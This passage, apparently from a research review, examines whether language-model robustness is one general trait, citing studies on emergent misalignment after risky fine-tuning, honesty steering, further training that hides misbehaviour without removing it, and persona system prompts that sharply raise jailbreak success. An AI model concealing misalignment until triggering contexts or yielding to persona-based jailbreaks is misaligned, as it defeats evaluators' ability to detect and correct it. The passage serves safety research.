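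Repairing one behaviour does not necessarily repair others. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Adjusting the model's activations towards honesty then raised the honesty score to 79.4% with one method and 74.6% with another, but the model still gave misaligned answers 24.2% and 20.8% of the time. If a single trait controlled both, raising honesty so far above its original level should have removed nearly all the misalignment.

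Further training can hide a model's misbehavior without removing it. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes experiments in which further training on harmless data made models look normal on general tests, but they still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original bad training data. A treatment that improves many scores at once may therefore have taught the model to behave well only in some contexts.

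Emergent misalignment shows that many kinds of bad behaviour can have a common cause. It is weaker evidence for a general robustness trait, because most tests for it do not involve an attack or a change of wording. A model could do well on all of them and still be vulnerable to jailbreaks. Damage can also spread more widely than improvement. Harmful training might disrupt many behaviours at once, even if released models differ in each behaviour for separate reasons.

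### Corrupted text

Consistency under rewording has no well-established counterpart to the refusal direction. *How Perturbations Propagate* looked for shared effects by giving six kinds of corrupted text to four versions of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models. In the smallest GPT-2, replacing 30% of the words changed the output about as much as replacing 30% of the tokens (the pieces a model divides text into), but replacing tokens made the model considerably worse at predicting the text. Typos and random characters made the activations in early layers less complex by one measure, while random tokens made them more complex.

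The researchers then looked for components that mattered for more than one kind of corruption. They ran the model on corrupted text but replaced the output of one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, with its output on clean text. If the model's predictions improved, that head had probably contributed to the damage. The improvement was generally larger for heads with a stronger tendency to copy tokens. The rank correlation between copying and improvement was 0.74 when the text contained random tokens and 0.60 when its tokens were out of order.

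These two kinds of corruption may therefore disrupt some of the same components. The method requires the clean and corrupted texts to have the same number of tokens, so the researchers could not use it on typos or synonyms. They also caution that the heads may matter for a reason other than copying. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is far weaker than current models, which may handle corrupted text differently.

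### One model with several personas

*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured the same models under different conditions, much as Schmiedek and colleagues tested the same people on different days. The study gave seven older open models system prompts describing five personalities, such as an agreeable or a conscientious one. It kept the text of each jailbreak the same and changed only the persona.

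Giving Llama 2 7B the conscientious persona raised one attack's success rate from 2% to 58%. Ordinary role prompts shared online also changed attack success rates. Asking Llama 2 13B to act as a philosophy tutor raised the rate by 50 percentage points, while asking it to act as a performance engineer lowered it by 10.

The conscientious persona raised the success rate of one attack on Llama 2 7B by 56 percentage points, but it raised a second attack's by only 4 points and did not change a third's. If the persona changed a general resistance to jailbreaks, it should have affected all three attacks similarly. Its effect also differed between models, since the first attack's success rate on Llama 2 13B stayed at 14%.

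Park and colleagues emphasise that in 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one persona made the attack more successful. This does not show that personas usually weaken a model. If having no persona were no better or worse than having any of the five personas, it would have the highest success rate of the six conditions about one time in six, so we would expect some persona to exceed it in 17 or 18 of the 21 combinations.

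Models can differ consistently in robustness despite these swings. In the published success rates for the attack that varied most on Llama 2 7B, differences between the seven models' averages account for about 88% of the variance, mainly because the two Llama 2 models resisted much better than the other five. A study across these models would find some reliably more resistant than others, even though a single sentence in the system prompt can remove most of one model's resistance.

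For Llama 2 13B, Park and colleagues also found a direction in the activations that separated successful attacks from failed ones. The further a persona moved the model along this direction, the more often the attack succeeded, with a correlation of 0.94 across the five personas and the default. The same direction gave a correlation of 0.61 for the role prompts from the internet. It may reflect the mechanism that governs refusal, but the researchers did not alter the activations to see whether the success rate changed, so they have not shown that the direction causes the difference in success rates.
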